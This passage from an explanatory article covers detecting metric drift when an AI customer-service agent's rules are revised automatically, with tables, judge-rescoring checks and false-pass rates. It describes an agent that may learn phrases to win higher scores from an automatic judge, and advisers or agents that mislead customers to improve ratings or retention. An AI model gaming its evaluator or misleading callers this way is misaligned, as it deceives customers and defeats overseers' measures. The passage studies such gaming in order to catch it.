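| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Going by the immediate ratings, a company would have chosen the adviser that left shoppers worse off.

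For the method to work, the simulator has to work out the outcome without relying on what the adviser told the shopper. Otherwise, the adviser could improve its ratings by making the outcome look better. Liang and colleagues argue that if this condition holds, even an inaccurate simulator gives the adviser no incentive to mislead. But the simulator also has to be right about the outcome often enough to reward good advice. That was easy in this study because a table listed each product's features.

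The refund company could use the same approach to test promises. If the agent tells a caller that a plan includes roaming, software can check the plan and give the result to a simulated caller before it rates the conversation. A simulator is much less useful for predicting whether a customer will stay. For that, the company could ask a random sample of real callers to rate their calls again after the next bill.

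### How to notice drift

The company can start by listing or plotting each tested revision's effect on the early signal against its effect on the final outcome. The figures below are invented.

| Revision | Change in share who agree to stay | Change in six-month retention |
|---|---|---|
| First | +5 points | +3 points |
| Second | +4 points | +2 points |
| Third | +5 points | 0 points |
| Fourth | +6 points | −1 point |

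With 2,300 callers per version, each retention figure has a standard error of 1.4 points, so neither of the last two results is alarming on its own. But the first two revisions raised retention by an average of 2.5 points, and the last two lowered it by an average of 0.5. That three-point difference is about twice its standard error, which is enough reason to stop relying on the early signal until the company knows more.

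*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated model-training system that detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while performance on the external target hadn't moved. The system then began to look for changes that improved target performance even if they lowered the internal score.

The refund company would need two years to fill in those four rows. It can check the combined effect of its revisions sooner by comparing against the callers it keeps on January's rule book. That comparison is precise enough to detect the five-point loss from 50 small changes.

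The automatic judge needs checking too, since its standards may shift when the model behind it changes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests having it rescore a fixed set of answers regularly and comparing the scores with human ratings. If the correlation falls far enough below its starting level, people investigate. According to the survey, nobody has yet validated this method. It would also miss a new phrase that the agent has started using to get higher scores from the judge, because a fixed set of old calls won't contain that phrase.

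Staff can find such phrases by reading recent calls chosen at random. They should rate each call before seeing its automatic score, then count how many of the bad calls the automatic judge passed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this false-pass rate as a direct measure of how far a judge has drifted. Suppose staff read 200 calls in January and find 40 failures, 10 of which the judge had passed. If they find 40 failures again in July and the judge had passed 20, the false-pass rate has doubled from 25% to 50%, a rise that chance alone would rarely produce.

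The company should also keep one measure that it never uses to choose between rules. For example, it could ask a random sample of callers whether their next bill matched what the agent had told them. The automatic editor shouldn't see the results. If they get worse for two quarters in a row, the company should pause automatic revision and look for the cause. Because these pauses still let the measure influence the rules indirectly, the company should replace it occasionally, just as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends adding new cases to test sets.

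Some drift is easier to see in the rule book. Once a year, someone who didn't write the rules can read them all and describe what the agent seems to be for. If the answer is "keeping calls short and pleasant" but the recorded purpose is to keep customers who would otherwise leave over price, the rules have drifted. The reader can also count how many rules serve each purpose and how many specify when the agent should not act. To see whether the changes affect what callers hear, the team can replay 50 saved calls under both January's rule book and the current one, then have someone compare the replies side by side without knowing which rule book produced which.

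This reading will also turn up rules that are no longer needed, such as a workaround for a model the company has stopped using or an instruction about a discontinued plan. The owner should confirm that the original reason no longer applies, replay saved calls without the rule and then retire it. A lack of recent failures is not enough to justify retiring a rule. Retired rules should stay on file with the reason they were removed, so that an automatic editor doesn't propose them again the next month.

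### Judgement about unmeasured aims

Several of these checks depend on people's opinions, which can be arbitrary, while a score at least applies the same standard to every change. A manager who can reject a change because it seems wrong can also protect a favourite rule or give in to whoever argues the longest. OpenAI's testers were right about the GPT-4o update, but in its account the company didn't report how often similar doubts had been unfounded.

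The company can limit this problem by letting reviewers delay a change but not adopt one, and by requiring them to write down which customers the change might harm and what evidence would prove them wrong. Two reviewers should read the same calls separately. If they agree hardly more often than they would by chance, the company shouldn't let their opinions delay a change.

The company could also check the reviewers' decisions. It could take a few rejected changes at random from those that could not seriously hurt anyone, and put them through an ordinary test. If most do well, the reviewers are being too cautious.

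Relying on a score still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the score. The four-hour target for pneumonia antibiotics applied the same standard to every hospital, but it may have led doctors to diagnose pneumonia in patients who didn't have it.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, strong pressure on a score does little harm if the unmeasured part of the work is minor or improves along with the measured part. Rules about billing dates come close to meeting this condition. Refund rules don't, because an agent can get more callers to agree to stay by giving away money or making misleading promises. For those rules, using some judgement, even if it is inconsistent, probably does less harm than using none.
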